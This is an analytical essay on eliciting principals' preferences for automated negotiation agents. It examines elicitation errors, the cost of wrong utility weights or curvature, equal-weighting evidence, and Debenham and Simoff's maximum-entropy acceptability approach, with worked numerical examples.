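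Between 70% and 80% of the musician's representatives correctly ordered the options for concerts, royalties and the bonus, where the musician's preference rose or fell steadily down the list. Fewer correctly ordered the options for songs, where the musician wanted more songs up to 14 but liked 15 less. They did worst on the relative importance of the issues, which only 34.5% of those who saw circles and 28% of those who saw bars ranked correctly. The case made this harder than necessary, because two issues were equally important and Inspire's form listed the last two issues in a different order from the description. But even when the researchers allowed differences of up to five points between the tied issues, 81 of the 174 students who saw circles had the issues in the wrong order.

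An earlier Inspire experiment by Gregory Kersten and colleagues indicates how large such errors can be for a whole deal. Their agents also learned the principal's preferences from words and pictures. The agents' scores for the deals they reached were right on average, but the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the agents would misjudge roughly a third of deals by more than 15 points. A principal negotiating one contract can't rely on errors averaging out over many deals.

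These students were transcribing someone else's priorities rather than working out their own, and better charts and forms could probably prevent many of the mistakes. The results show that people can enter even clear priorities into the software incorrectly, but they don't show that principals lack clear priorities. A manager who is also unsure of the priorities will presumably do no better.

### Error, gaps and construction

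There are three ways to explain why people's answers are so unstable, and they call for different designs.

The manager may have a definite preference and report it badly. This is what happened in the Inspire experiments, where a correct answer existed. It may also explain many preference reversals, if people know which bet they prefer but make mistakes when they put a dollar value on it. A designer who accepts this explanation has a measurement problem, and the sensible response is to ask more questions, average the answers and correct for any known bias in the method.

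The manager may also have only a partial preference. They may be sure that a 24-month warranty is worth between $1,000 and $3,500 but have no view on where in that range its value lies. An interviewer who insists on a figure will get one, such as $2,670, and once it is in the software it looks as reliable as the manager's preference for paying less. More questions would only produce more made-up figures. The designer should instead let the manager say "I don't know", record the range, and have the agent check with the manager if a deal depends on the warranty's exact value.

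Slovic argued in 1995 for a more radical view, that people often construct their preferences while answering. On this view, the manager had no exchange rate between price and warranty until the analyst asked for one, so there is no earlier figure to check the answer against. A different question would have produced a different rate, which means the choice of question partly determines the agent's utility function. In 1993, Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had compared the analyst's job under these conditions to an architect's rather than an archaeologist's, because the analyst has to build a defensible set of preferences instead of uncovering an existing one. For a negotiating agent, that means using questions that resemble the real decision, showing the manager which deals the agent would accept under the finished function, and asking whether the manager would stand by them.

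Random error can't fully explain the inconsistencies in the experiments, because they run in predictable directions. The experiments are less helpful for telling whether people misreport preferences they already have or construct them when asked, since in both cases answers would change with how the question is asked. Different explanations could also apply to different issues. The same manager could be certain about wanting to pay less, vague about the warranty, and have no opinion on payment terms until someone brings them up.

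This makes Debenham and Simoff's premise more plausible for some priorities than for others. People can usually tell without help that a lower price is better, but they find it harder to say how much of one thing they would give up for another. An agent needs that information to have a usable utility function over several issues.

### Checking the answers, and what it costs

Decision analysts have long known that first answers are unreliable, so a good analyst asks overlapping questions, shows the client where the answers conflict and lets the client revise them. The weights of 0.60 on price and 0.40 on warranty imply that the firm would pay about $2,670 for the warranty, so the analyst should ask whether it would. If the manager says that $2,000 is the limit, the swing in warranty is worth half of the $4,000 swing in price, and the weights become 0.67 and 0.33.

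Evidence suggests that people can learn to be consistent. In experiments that Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu published in 1990, participants soon stopped reversing their preferences when the reversals cost them money in repeated trades. Averaging repeated answers also reduces random error. If a manager's answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of four answers has a standard deviation of 7.5.

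But a bias that comes from the type of question will still be there after the fourth repetition. The analyst can expose it by using another type, as with the standard gamble and the coin toss, but can't tell from the conflicting answers which one to keep. The manager has to decide that, and the decision may itself create a preference that wasn't there before. That isn't necessarily bad, because there is more reason to hold a manager to the final number if they have seen the conflict and thought about it than if they answered a single question. The reply is therefore stronger if the purpose of elicitation is to help principals form a considered view than if it is to measure a view they already hold.

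Eliciting these numbers also takes a lot of the principal's time. The negotiation with ten issues and five options on each needed 39 numbers. At five comparisons per number, the manager would face 195 questions, or 390 if the analyst checked everything with a second method. Answering all 390 at 20 seconds each would take more than two hours. A company might accept this when buying a factory but would be unlikely to when buying a van, since saving a manager's time is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

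Negotiation researchers call this problem the preference acquisition bottleneck, and for a long time many of them worked around it. *Knowledge-based acquisition of tradeoff preferences of negotiating agents* criticizes developers for concentrating on efficient and effective algorithms while typically leaving unspecified how an agent would learn what its owner wanted. In 2017, sixteen years after Jennings and colleagues raised the challenge of learning enough about users' preferences without bothering them too much, Baarslag and colleagues judged it still mostly unaddressed. They warn of "elicitation fatigue", especially in matters such as privacy settings, where people are reluctant to spend any time at all. In *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) also list the difficulty of elicitation among the main obstacles to wider use of negotiating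 agents. They repeat an older criticism that models in which agents only exchange offers usually assume that preferences are fixed and completely known before the talks begin.

To reduce the work of eliciting preferences, Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, propose an agent that spreads its questions over the negotiation and weighs the burden of each one against its likely benefit. Reusing the answers can also reduce the work. As Baarslag and colleagues note, the effort is more worthwhile for an agent that handles similar negotiations repeatedly, though its principal's preferences may change in the meantime.

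A designer can also ask people only to rank their preferences. Chalamish and Kraus (2010), in *AutoMed*, tested this with 48 students, who worked in pairs on a job contract. One member of each pair divided 100 points among the issues and gave every option a number, while the other only ranked the issues and options. Ranking took an average of 3 minutes 32 seconds, against 5 minutes 6 seconds for the numbers. The students who ranked also found their task easier (8.75 against 7.75 out of 10). They believed they had been more accurate (8.49 against 7.88), but that belief is weak evidence of accuracy, and a ranking leaves out how much better one option is than another. Ranking saved only about a minute and a half, but the comparison was with a quick direct rating that included none of the checks decision analysts recommend.

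Chalamish and Kraus go further and claim that many real situations don't suit utility functions at all, especially those involving possible loss of life, imprisonment or serious injury. Their experiment on job contracts doesn't test this, and medicine offers a counterexample. Health researchers regularly use the standard gamble, which asks patients what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of a complete cure, and many patients give an answer. But a negotiator deciding how many hostages to trade for a concession is in a different position from a patient deciding about their own treatment, and may refuse to name a rate of exchange because any rate seems morally wrong.

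AutoMed, the mediation program that Chalamish and Kraus built, still uses a rate of exchange between issues when the negotiators refuse to name one. It has to compare whole agreements, so it turns the negotiators' rankings into scores by treating the steps between neighbouring options on an issue as equal. In a dispute over prison terms and compensation, the negotiators wouldn't have to say how much money a year in prison is worth, but the program's formula would still assign it a value.

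## What an error in the utility function does to the bargain

Debenham and Simoff's argument depends on an unstated assumption that errors in the utility function are large enough to affect the agent's decisions. Simple calculations show when this assumption holds.

### Wrong weights

Suppose a firm is negotiating the price and delivery time of machine parts. Its true weights are 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery, but its agent assumes 0.5 and 0.5. The firm's fallback scores 0.6 on both issues, so the reservation value is 0.6 whatever the weights. The supplier would accept either of two deals.

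| Deal | Price score | Delivery score | Agent's estimate | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Deal A is actually worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, which beats the fallback, but the agent values it at 0.55 and rejects it. The agent then accepts deal B, which it values at 0.65 but which is worth 0.55, leaving the firm worse off than if it had not negotiated. Each estimate is off by 0.10, less than the 15-point standard deviation that Kersten and colleagues found among Inspire's users.

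The size of an error in the weights is a poor guide to the damage it does. If the agent puts a weight of *w* on price, it values A at 0.3 + 0.5*w* and B at 0.9 − 0.5*w*. Both equal the reservation value when *w* is 0.6. The true weight is above 0.6, so an agent that assumed 0.61 or 0.95 would decide correctly about both deals. An agent that assumed 0.5 would get both wrong, even though 0.5 is closer to the true weight than 0.95 is.

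### Wrong curvature

An agent can also get the shape of a utility function wrong. Suppose two parties divide $100 by the Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, and get nothing if they disagree. If both have linear utility and the first party's share is *x*, the solution maximises *x*(100 − *x*) and each gets $50. If the agent instead models the first party with square-root utility, the solution maximises √*x* × (100 − *x*) and that party gets only $33.33.

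The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' utilities, so it depends on percentage changes in each. At an even split of $100, moving a dollar changes a linear party's utility by 2% but a square-root party's by only about 1%. The product therefore grows as money moves to the linear party, until the square-root party has $33.33. At that point, moving a dollar either way changes each party's utility by about 1.5%.

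If the first party's utility is really linear, the mistake costs it $16.67. Asking that party to rank sums of money would not reveal the mistake, because the linear and square-root functions both rank more money above less and differ only over gambles. A party with square-root utility would swap a coin toss between $100 and nothing for a certain $25, while a party with linear utility would want $50. A smaller mistake would cost the party less. If it said $42 instead of $50 for the coin toss, the matching curve would be roughly *x* to the power 0.8, and its share would be about $44. But the experiments on gambles and certainty equivalents showed that answers to such questions shift with how the analyst asks them.

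Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 the general result that, if the possible agreements involve no risk, making one party more risk-averse never reduces the other party's utility in the Nash solution. "More risk-averse" means that the party's new utility function is a concave transformation of the old one, so it bends more, as a square root does compared with a straight line.

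A designer can't safely assume that the principal doesn't mind risk when the agreements themselves are risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that risk aversion can then be an advantage. If a deal might leave a party worse off than no deal, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will agree. A van without a warranty is such a deal, since the firm might face a $6,000 breakdown. An agent that underestimates the firm's dislike of risk will accept too small a discount for going without cover.

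The result also depends on using Nash's solution. Osborne modelled the bargaining as a game of strategy and found that a party can be worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. In that model a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is.

### Correct utilities and a wrong prediction

Testing the Nash solution on people requires knowing their utilities, which are hard to elicit. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, explain how they avoided this problem in an experiment published in 1979. Pairs of players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets, and each player had their own cash prize to win. A player who got 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning their prize and otherwise won nothing. If winning has a utility of 1 and not winning has 0, then 40% of the tickets has a utility of 0.4 for every player, however they feel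 about risk.

The players sat at separate terminals and typed messages to anonymous opponents. Both prizes were $1 in one game, and they were $1.25 and $3.75 in another. Nash's solution gives each player half the tickets in both games, because changing a prize only changes the unit of that player's utility.

In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prizes, and the pairs agreed to split the tickets almost evenly in both games. In another eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes. When the prizes were unequal, the player with the $1.25 prize in these pairs got an average of 34.6 percentage points more of the tickets, roughly 67% against 33%. This was most of the way from an even split to the 75–25 split that would have equalised their expected winnings.

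So the prediction was off by about 17 points for each player, even though the experimenters had correctly measured how much each player valued their own chance of winning. A game theorist could reply that the players also cared about each other's winnings, so their tickets didn't capture everything they wanted. That is plausible, but an agent's designer would then have to measure another preference, whose effect depends on what each side knows. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) describe the underlying problem as the common game-theoretic assumption that a game's structure contains all the information relevant to playing it rationally.

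A second experiment casts doubt on the apparent support for Nash's solution from the even splits among players who knew only their own prizes. Roth and Malouf had players divide chips that they could exchange for cash. In some games, one player could receive up to 150 chips and the other only 75. For players who value money linearly, Nash's solution would give the first player 37.5 more chips than the second. Players who knew only what their own chips were worth tended to take equal numbers instead. Players in the first experiment may also have been halving whatever they could both see.

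These results matter most to an agent that bargains with people, who may reject an offer because of how it compares with the other side's share. Two software agents would compare shares only if their designers had programmed them to.

### The case for equal weights

The weights in a utility function may matter much less than the machine-parts example suggests. The best-known evidence is in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), which compares ways of weighting scores to make predictions. In one study, Dawes predicted the ratings that psychology professors would give their graduate students from test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college, all converted to a standard scale. Equally weighted predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. Predictions with weights fitted statistically to half the students had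 a correlation of 0.38 on new cases, and the admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19.

Fitted weights did better in a study of psychiatric diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. But in the three studies of graduate students that Dawes tabulates, equal weights beat fitted ones on new cases, because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in a small sample. A manager's answers to an interviewer contain errors too, so a designer might do better to skip the interview and weight every issue equally.

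Dawes explains that the best weights sit on a "flat maximum", meaning that moving away from them barely changes the predictions. For example, if scores X and Y are on a standard scale and unrelated to each other, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the second formula reverses the weights. As Dawes acknowledges, this robustness seems to require that the scores don't have negative correlations with each other. If the correlation between X and Y is *r*, the correlation between the two formulas is

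(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*).

This is 0.93 when *r* is 0.5 and zero when *r* is −0.8. When *r* is −0.9, it is −0.36, so options that do well on one formula tend to do badly on the other.

### Efficient deals

Terms in a negotiation seldom improve together, as students' grades and test scores often do, because the other side wants something in return for each improvement. Suppose the van dealer insists on a utility of 0.60 and the parties can name any price. The dealer would accept $13,000 with 24 months of warranty, $12,500 with 12 months or $12,000 with none. The firm's scores for these deals are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 on price, and 1, 0.7 and 0 on warranty, a correlation of −0.97. Including deals in which the dealer concedes more could make the correlation positive, but an agent doesn't need weights to prefer a lower price with the same warranty, only to choose between deals that trade one issue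 for another.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that this is true of nearly all decisions with several criteria. Once the chooser discards every option that another option beats on one criterion and at least matches on the rest, only "efficient" options remain, and any gain on one criterion comes at the expense of another. McClelland estimates that, when there are two criteria, the efficient options' scores on them typically have a correlation between −0.7 and −1.

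In one of McClelland's examples, the efficient options lie along a quarter circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option scores 0.95 and 0.32, for a utility of 0.79. Equal weights select the option that scores 0.71 on both criteria, so its true utility is also 0.71. Reversing the weights selects an option with a true utility of 0.47.

Equal weights therefore keep 90% of the available utility in this example, but that percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. A negotiator should measure gains relative to the fallback. With a reservation value of 0.6, equal weights would cut the gain from 0.19 to 0.11, a loss of more than 40%.

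McClelland also reworked one of Dawes's examples, the choice of a police bullet in Denver. Officials there disagreed about how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the injuries it would cause, so their advisers used equal weights. The city adopted a bullet that did better on both counts than its existing one. However, only three of the 80 bullets could be the best choice, whatever the weights. If the true weights were 0.7 on stopping power and 0.3 on avoiding injury, equal weights would have selected a bullet with only 65% of the best one's utility. The Denver officials had no agreed weights against which to measure such a loss, and equal weights gave them a compromise they could all accept, but a negotiating agent with one principal has less reason to compromise.

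Two sets of weights can produce similar scores but lead to different choices. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) gives an example with eight imaginary cars, four of them efficient. Utilities calculated from equal weights have a correlation of 0.90 with those calculated from the buyer's true weights, but equal weights select a car worth 17.3% less to the buyer. Dawes's correlations measure how well a formula predicts across all the cases, so they don't measure the loss from a single choice like this one.

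The same thing can happen with real options. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, applied three weighting schemes to 24 cars that the Automobile Club of Southern California had scored on eleven characteristics. Each scheme produced a different "best" car. According to McClelland, the car chosen with equal weights was worth 59 points on the club's own weights, compared with 68 for the club's choice.

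A weaker form of Dawes's argument still holds, because the weights often don't have to be precise. In the quarter-circle example, where the true weight is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the maximum utility. McClelland concludes that losses are generally small if the agent ranks the issues correctly by importance. For the machine parts, knowing only that price matters more than delivery would suggest weights of about 0.67 and 0.33, which are accurate enough for the agent to accept A and reject B. But in the Inspire experiments, many students got the order of importance wrong.

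### Errors that change the choice

An error in the utility function does no harm if the agent would make the same choices without it. Suppose the firm's agent values the van's 24-month warranty at $2,670 and is choosing among the three deals that the dealer would accept. It will choose the van at $13,000 with the 24-month warranty. If the manager would pay only $2,000 for the warranty, that deal is still the best of the three.

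If the manager would pay only $1,500 for the longer warranty, the best deal is $12,500 with 12 months. The manager values the shorter warranty at 70% of $1,500, or $1,050. After subtracting the warranty's value, the best deal costs $11,450 and the agent's deal costs $11,500, so the agent's $1,170 error in valuing the warranty costs the firm only $50. The firm would lose the full $1,000 difference between the most expensive and cheapest deals only if the manager placed no value on the warranty.

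Such losses can be at most twice the agent's largest error in valuing a deal. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the agent may overrate the deal it chooses by 0.05 and underrate the best one by 0.05, so its choice can be at most 0.10 worse than the best. A loss of 0.10 is minor if the best deal beats the fallback by 0.50. If the best deal beats it by only 0.05, as in the machine-parts example, the same loss leaves the agent worse off than the fallback would. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible when the parties have little to gain from agreeing, or when the agent badly misjudges an important issue.

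Whether an error changes the agent's choice also depends on what the agent is deciding. An error that leaves the deals and the fallback in the right order won't affect a final decision to accept or refuse, but it can still lead the agent to make the wrong offer.

A designer can often find out in advance whether the remaining uncertainty matters. McClelland recommends listing the plausible sets of weights, finding the best option under each, and calculating how much the principal would lose by using one set when another is correct. If the machine-parts firm is sure that its weight on price is between 0.65 and 0.80, the agent doesn't need a more exact figure to decide between A and B. If the range is 0.50 to 0.80, the agent should ask whether the weight is above 0.60. But this check covers only errors the designer has thought of. Varying how much the players in Roth and Malouf's experiment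 valued their own prizes would not have revealed that they also cared about each other's.

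## Replacing utility with the probability that a deal is acceptable

A designer might try to build an agent without a utility function if a wrong one can cost the principal money. For every deal, the agent that Debenham and Simoff propose estimates the probability that the opponent would accept it and the probability that it will prove acceptable to the agent's own side. The agent derives both estimates from what it has observed. In later papers, Debenham and Carles Sierra call this kind of program an information-based agent.

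### Beliefs, decay and maximum entropy

The agent keeps a knowledge base of statements it treats as certain, such as the rule that a buyer who would pay $15 would also pay $14. It also keeps a belief set of statements with probabilities attached. For example, if a buyer refused to pay $8 two days ago, the agent might now assign a probability of 0.1 to the statement that the buyer would pay $8.

The figure isn't zero because information goes out of date. In Debenham and Simoff's design, the probability moves in a straight line towards 0.5, which stands for "maybe, maybe not", and the agent drops the belief when it gets close. Debenham, in *Information-Based Agents Model other Agents by Observing their Actions*, uses a different rule:

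new probability = *ρ* × old probability + (1 − *ρ*)/*d*

Here *d* is the number of possibilities, and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the information decays. For a yes-or-no question with *ρ* at 0.9, a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.14 after one step and 0.176 after two. Debenham concedes that little seems to be known about how quickly real information, such as news, loses its value. The designer therefore has to choose the rate.

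A handful of beliefs leaves most deals without a probability. To fill the gaps, the agent lists the possible worlds, which are all the complete accounts of what the buyer would accept that fit its knowledge base. It then gives each world a probability. Usually many sets of probabilities would fit its beliefs, and it picks the set with the highest entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

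Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one world is certain and highest when all worlds are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes recommended the maximum entropy distribution as the "least biased estimate possible on the given information".

Suppose the most a buyer would pay is $10, $11, $12 or $13. With no other information, the agent gives each of these four worlds a probability of 0.25, for an entropy of 2 (using logarithms to base 2). Now suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that the buyer would pay $12. The worlds with limits of $12 and $13 must then share a probability of 0.2, and the other two must share 0.8. Entropy is highest when both amounts are divided evenly, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.72. Putting the whole 0.2 on the $12 world would lower the entropy to 1.52 and rule out a limit of $13 without evidence. The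 maximum entropy estimate of the probability that the buyer would pay $13 is therefore 0.1.

### The chance that the opponent will accept

In Debenham and Simoff's protocol, both sides make an opening offer at the same time, and the agent treats these offers as the limits of the possible range. Suppose the agent is selling an item that it values at $10. It asks for $20, and the buyer offers $8. In whole dollars, the most the buyer would pay is then one of the twelve amounts from $8 to $19, and maximum entropy makes them equally likely. The chance that the buyer accepts a price of *x* is (20 − *x*)/12, so the seller's expected gain is

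(*x* − 10) × (20 − *x*)/12.

This is highest halfway between the two prices at which it is zero, so the best offer is

(20 + 10)/2 = $15,

with an expected gain of about $2.08. The buyer's opening offer of $8 affects the size of the expected gain, but not which price is best.

The game-theoretic seller uses the same formula, but with a guessed upper limit on the buyer's valuation in place of the opening price. Debenham and Simoff prefer the opening price because the agent has seen the buyer refuse it, whereas nobody can observe a valuation. They also recognise that a buyer may refuse a price below its valuation in the hope of a better one. This somewhat supports their approach, since a seller needs to know what the buyer will accept, and a valuation is only a guide to that.

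But the seller itself chose the opening price. If it had asked for $30, by the same reasoning it should ask for $20 next, even though the buyer is the same and a refusal of $30 reveals less than a refusal of $20. A game theorist's upper limit may also be a bad guess, but it wouldn't rise just because the seller had asked for more.

The opening offers matter less as the talks go on. Between the buyer's latest offer and the seller's latest refused price, the agent's estimate changes in a straight line. Suppose the buyer has refused $16 and offered $11, and the agent now believes that the buyer would accept those prices with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. A price of $13 is three-fifths of the way from $16 to $11, so its probability is

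0.2 + 3/5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.62.

### Price and warranty together

Debenham and Simoff also work through a sale with two issues, a price in whole dollars and a warranty of zero to four years. The seller opens by asking $21 with a four-year warranty, and the buyer offers $10 with none. The seller then asks $16 with two years, and the buyer offers $11 with one. Finally, the seller asks $14 with two years, and the buyer offers $13 with three. In this version the offers and refusals don't decay.

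The agent assumes that the buyer prefers lower prices and longer warranties. A buyer who refused $14 with two years would therefore refuse $14 with one, and a buyer who offered $13 for three years would also pay $13 for four. These rules settle most of the 50 deals between the opening offers and leave 21 uncertain. Supplying the item costs the seller $13.00 with a three-year warranty and $14.50 with a four-year one. The best offers are:

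| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Surplus | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, $17 | 0.3636 | $2.50 | $0.91 |
| 4 years, $18 | 0.2727 | $3.50 | $0.95 |
| 4 years, $19 | 0.1818 | $4.50 | $0.82 |
| 3 years, $17 | 0.1818 | $4.00 | $0.73 |

The seller should ask $18 with four years. It can work this out without assuming that the buyer even has a utility function.

The probabilities depend heavily on how the agent lists the possible worlds. Debenham and Simoff count 51 worlds before the later offers arrive, one for each of the 50 deals that could be the buyer's limit and one in which no deal is acceptable. In each world with a limit, the buyer accepts any deal that has at least as long a warranty as the limit and costs no more. This leaves out a buyer who would pay up to $14 for a three-year warranty and up to $17 for a four-year one, because no single deal marks that buyer's limit.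 Such a buyer is ordinary and satisfies both of the agent's rules about preferences.

Counting every pattern of acceptance that the two rules allow gives the agent 3,003 worlds. After the same offers and refusals, maximum entropy assigns a 58% chance of acceptance to $18 with four years, and the expected surplus rises from $0.95 to $2.04. The best offer stays the same in this case, but an agent deciding whether to make it or walk away would have a very different estimate.

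This problem is called representation dependence, and Debenham discusses it in an example about a used car. He divides the possible prices into ten intervals of $200 and an eleventh for $7,000 or more. Without further information, maximum entropy gives each interval a probability of 1/11. Replacing the ten intervals with five of $400 would raise the probability of $7,000 or more to 1/6. Debenham regards this as a strength, because designers can choose intervals that they consider equally likely. But a designer who can do that already has a probability distribution in mind, so the estimates no longer come only from what the agent has observed.

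He lists three other difficulties with maximum entropy. The method treats the agent's information as all there is to know, so the agent may behave strangely if something important is missing. The agent's beliefs must be consistent, so it may have to discard useful information. The calculation can also be slow.

Decay can itself create inconsistencies. In a second version of the warranty example, the agent's probability that the buyer would pay $16 for two years has risen to 0.4 since the refusal, while its more recent estimate for $14 is only 0.2. The buyer can't be more likely to pay the higher price, so the agent discards the older belief.

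### Whether the deal is acceptable to the agent

The second distribution replaces the agent's own utility function. It gives the probability that the agent will look back on a deal and think it was right to accept, an idea that Debenham and Simoff admit is vague. They break it down into four propositions, each with its own probability:

- **Suited:** the terms that the agent would receive are perfectly suited to its needs.
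- **Good:** the opponent will be a good party to do business with.
- **Fair:** people would generally consider this a good deal for the agent.
- **Me:** the deal is acceptable on strictly subjective grounds.

The agent takes *Good* from ratings and past dealings, and *Fair* from market data. For *Suited*, it asks for a probability for whichever offer would reduce the entropy most, and repeats this until the results look satisfactory. Debenham and Simoff call the process "tedious". For *Me*, someone gives a probability near 0 to deals they would never accept and near 1 to those that would delight them, then adds figures by hand until the distribution seems right.

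Maximum entropy can reduce the number of answers needed. In the used-car example, Debenham's agent has data on two recent sales, a similar car at about $6,500 with three years of warranty and a less similar one at about $5,500 with one year. It assigns these terms probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of being fair. From these figures, a base price and the assumption that buyers like low prices and long warranties, it estimates probabilities for a table of 55 deals, including 0.85 for about $6,100 with two years. The same technique could fill in *Me* from a few answers instead of one for every deal, but the other probabilities would be calculated by maximum entropy and may not match what the principal wants.

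A Bayesian network combines the four propositions. The designer specifies how likely a deal is to be acceptable for each combination of true and false propositions. Debenham and Simoff give 0 to all twelve combinations in which *Me* or *Suited* is false. Their example uses these figures for the other four:

| | Fair | Not fair |
|---|---|---|
| Good opponent | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Not a good opponent | 0.1 | 0.05 |

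If each proposition has a probability of 0.9, they report that the deal has an acceptability of 0.75. Treating the propositions as independent gives a lower figure. *Me* and *Suited* are both true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The other two contribute

0.81 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.8555,

so the acceptability is 0.81 × 0.8555 = 0.69. The only causal link that Debenham and Simoff think possible is between *Fair* and *Me*, and even if those two were always true or false together, the result would be only 0.74.

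The discrepancy matters because the agent accepts a deal when its acceptability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent would accept this deal using the printed figure but refuse it using the recalculated one. The decision is also sensitive to the designer's figures. Changing the figure for an unfair deal with a good opponent from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the acceptability to 0.71, and the agent would accept.

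### Choosing what to offer

Debenham and Simoff describe three strategies for making offers. Suppose the firm's agent has set its threshold at 0.60 and is considering three prices for a van with a 24-month warranty:

| Price | Acceptable to the firm | Acceptable to the dealer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| $13,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| $14,000 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 |

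A greedy agent picks the deal most acceptable to its own side that the opponent might realistically take, which here is $12,000. Debenham and Simoff recommend this strategy when the opponent is desperate to trade. A confident agent maximises the product of the two probabilities and offers $13,000. An agent that is keen to trade offers $14,000, the deal the opponent is most likely to accept among those that reach the agent's own threshold.

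The last strategy could be expensive for the firm, which can already get an identical van and warranty elsewhere for $14,000. An agent using it gives up everything above its threshold to raise the chance of agreement. The principal's result then depends almost entirely on the threshold, which someone has to choose.

### Acceptability as a kind of utility

Most of this design concerns the opponent. In the warranty example, Debenham and Simoff assume that the seller knows its own utility function, including the $14.50 cost of supplying the item with a four-year warranty. The example therefore shows how an agent can bargain without knowing what the other side wants, which game theory can also handle. It leaves out the case where the principal's own priorities are uncertain, which was the reason for avoiding utility functions.

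The product strategy also has the form of expected utility, since it multiplies a deal's acceptability, which serves as its value to the agent, by the chance of getting it. Debenham makes this explicit in his 2004 paper, where he defines the value of an offer as its acceptability if the opponent accepts and zero if not. He then calculates the average, allowing for later rounds and the risk that the opponent walks away. A deal with an acceptability of 0.8 and an even chance of success is then as good as a certain deal with an acceptability of 0.4. This comparison depends on how much better one deal is than another, so the agent still needs cardinal numbers.

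Debenham and Simoff present utility as a special case of acceptability. If an agent knows its utility function, it can ignore the other three propositions and set the probability of *Me* to

½ × (1 + surplus/largest possible surplus)

for deals with a positive surplus, and to zero for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, it then accepts every profitable deal and no others.

This reproduces a utility maximiser's final decision to accept or refuse, but not its offers. In the warranty example, with $20 as the highest possible price, the formula gives $18 with a four-year warranty an acceptability of 0.82. Multiplying this by the buyer's 0.2727 chance of accepting gives 0.22. For $15 with the same warranty, the acceptability is 0.55 and the buyer's chance of accepting is 0.5454, so the product is 0.30. A seller who maximises this product would therefore ask for $15, with an expected surplus of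 $0.27, although asking for $18 has an expected surplus of $0.95.

The strategy goes wrong because it assigns a value of 0 to reaching no agreement and about 0.5 to a deal with almost no surplus, even though the two are worth nearly the same to the seller. An agent that multiplies probabilities in this way should first subtract the value of its fallback.

The economists Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi had already shown in 1996 that expected utility can be read as the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Suppose the firm isn't sure of the most it should pay for the van, and this limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $14,000. A price of $13,000 has a 0.25 probability of being within the limit, which is the same as the score the firm's utility function gave that price. Any utility function that runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the terms improve can be read this way, provided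 that the target doesn't depend on how the gamble turns out.

A curved utility function corresponds to a target that is more likely to fall in some parts of the range than in others. In the earlier division of $100, the party with square-root utility valued a coin toss for the whole sum at $25, so on Castagnoli and LiCalzi's reading there is a 50% chance that its target is below $25. With linear utility, there is a 50% chance that the target is below $50.

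This gives Debenham and Simoff's probabilities a clearer meaning. A manager may find it more natural to say how likely $13,000 is to be good enough than to compare it with a gamble, and the answer has a definite scale. But the result is mathematically a utility function, so the agent still needs one. Experiments could test whether people answer questions about targets more consistently than questions about gambles, but Debenham and Simoff report none.

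Under the target reading, an agent also loses information if the principal's standard is definite. If the firm knows that it will pay up to $13,000 and no more, prices of $10,000 and $13,000 are both certain to be acceptable, so their acceptability doesn't reflect the $3,000 difference between them.

### What Debenham and Sierra say in reply

Debenham and Sierra might object that this treats acceptability as a measure of value when they mean it as a measure of certainty. In *An Information-Based model for Trust*, Sierra and Debenham (2005) warn against assuming that a deal is better because it has a higher probability of being acceptable. An agent may be less sure about a deal because it couldn't find reliable information.

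The probability that a deal is acceptable is a reasonable thing to measure, but using it in place of utility makes the product strategy harder to justify. Suppose the firm is 90% sure that a familiar van at $13,000 is acceptable, though only just good enough, and 60% sure about an unfamiliar van at $10,000, which would be a bargain if sound. If the two sellers are equally likely to agree, the strategy always picks the familiar van, no matter how much money the other would save or how little harm it would do if it turned out badly. A low probability can mean that the principal has high standards, that the deal is poor, or that the agent knows too little, and the agent should respond differently in each case.

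Sierra and Debenham argue that calculating utility from uncertain and decaying information is futile. They want the agent to decide what is best from what it knows, without first estimating a distribution of utilities. This would save a step, but the agent still needs a standard for what counts as best. Their proposal to run the calculation backwards, to find which piece of information is lowering the probability that a deal is acceptable, is more persuasive. If the firm is unsure about a van only because it knows nothing about the dealer, its agent should look into the dealer before bargaining further.

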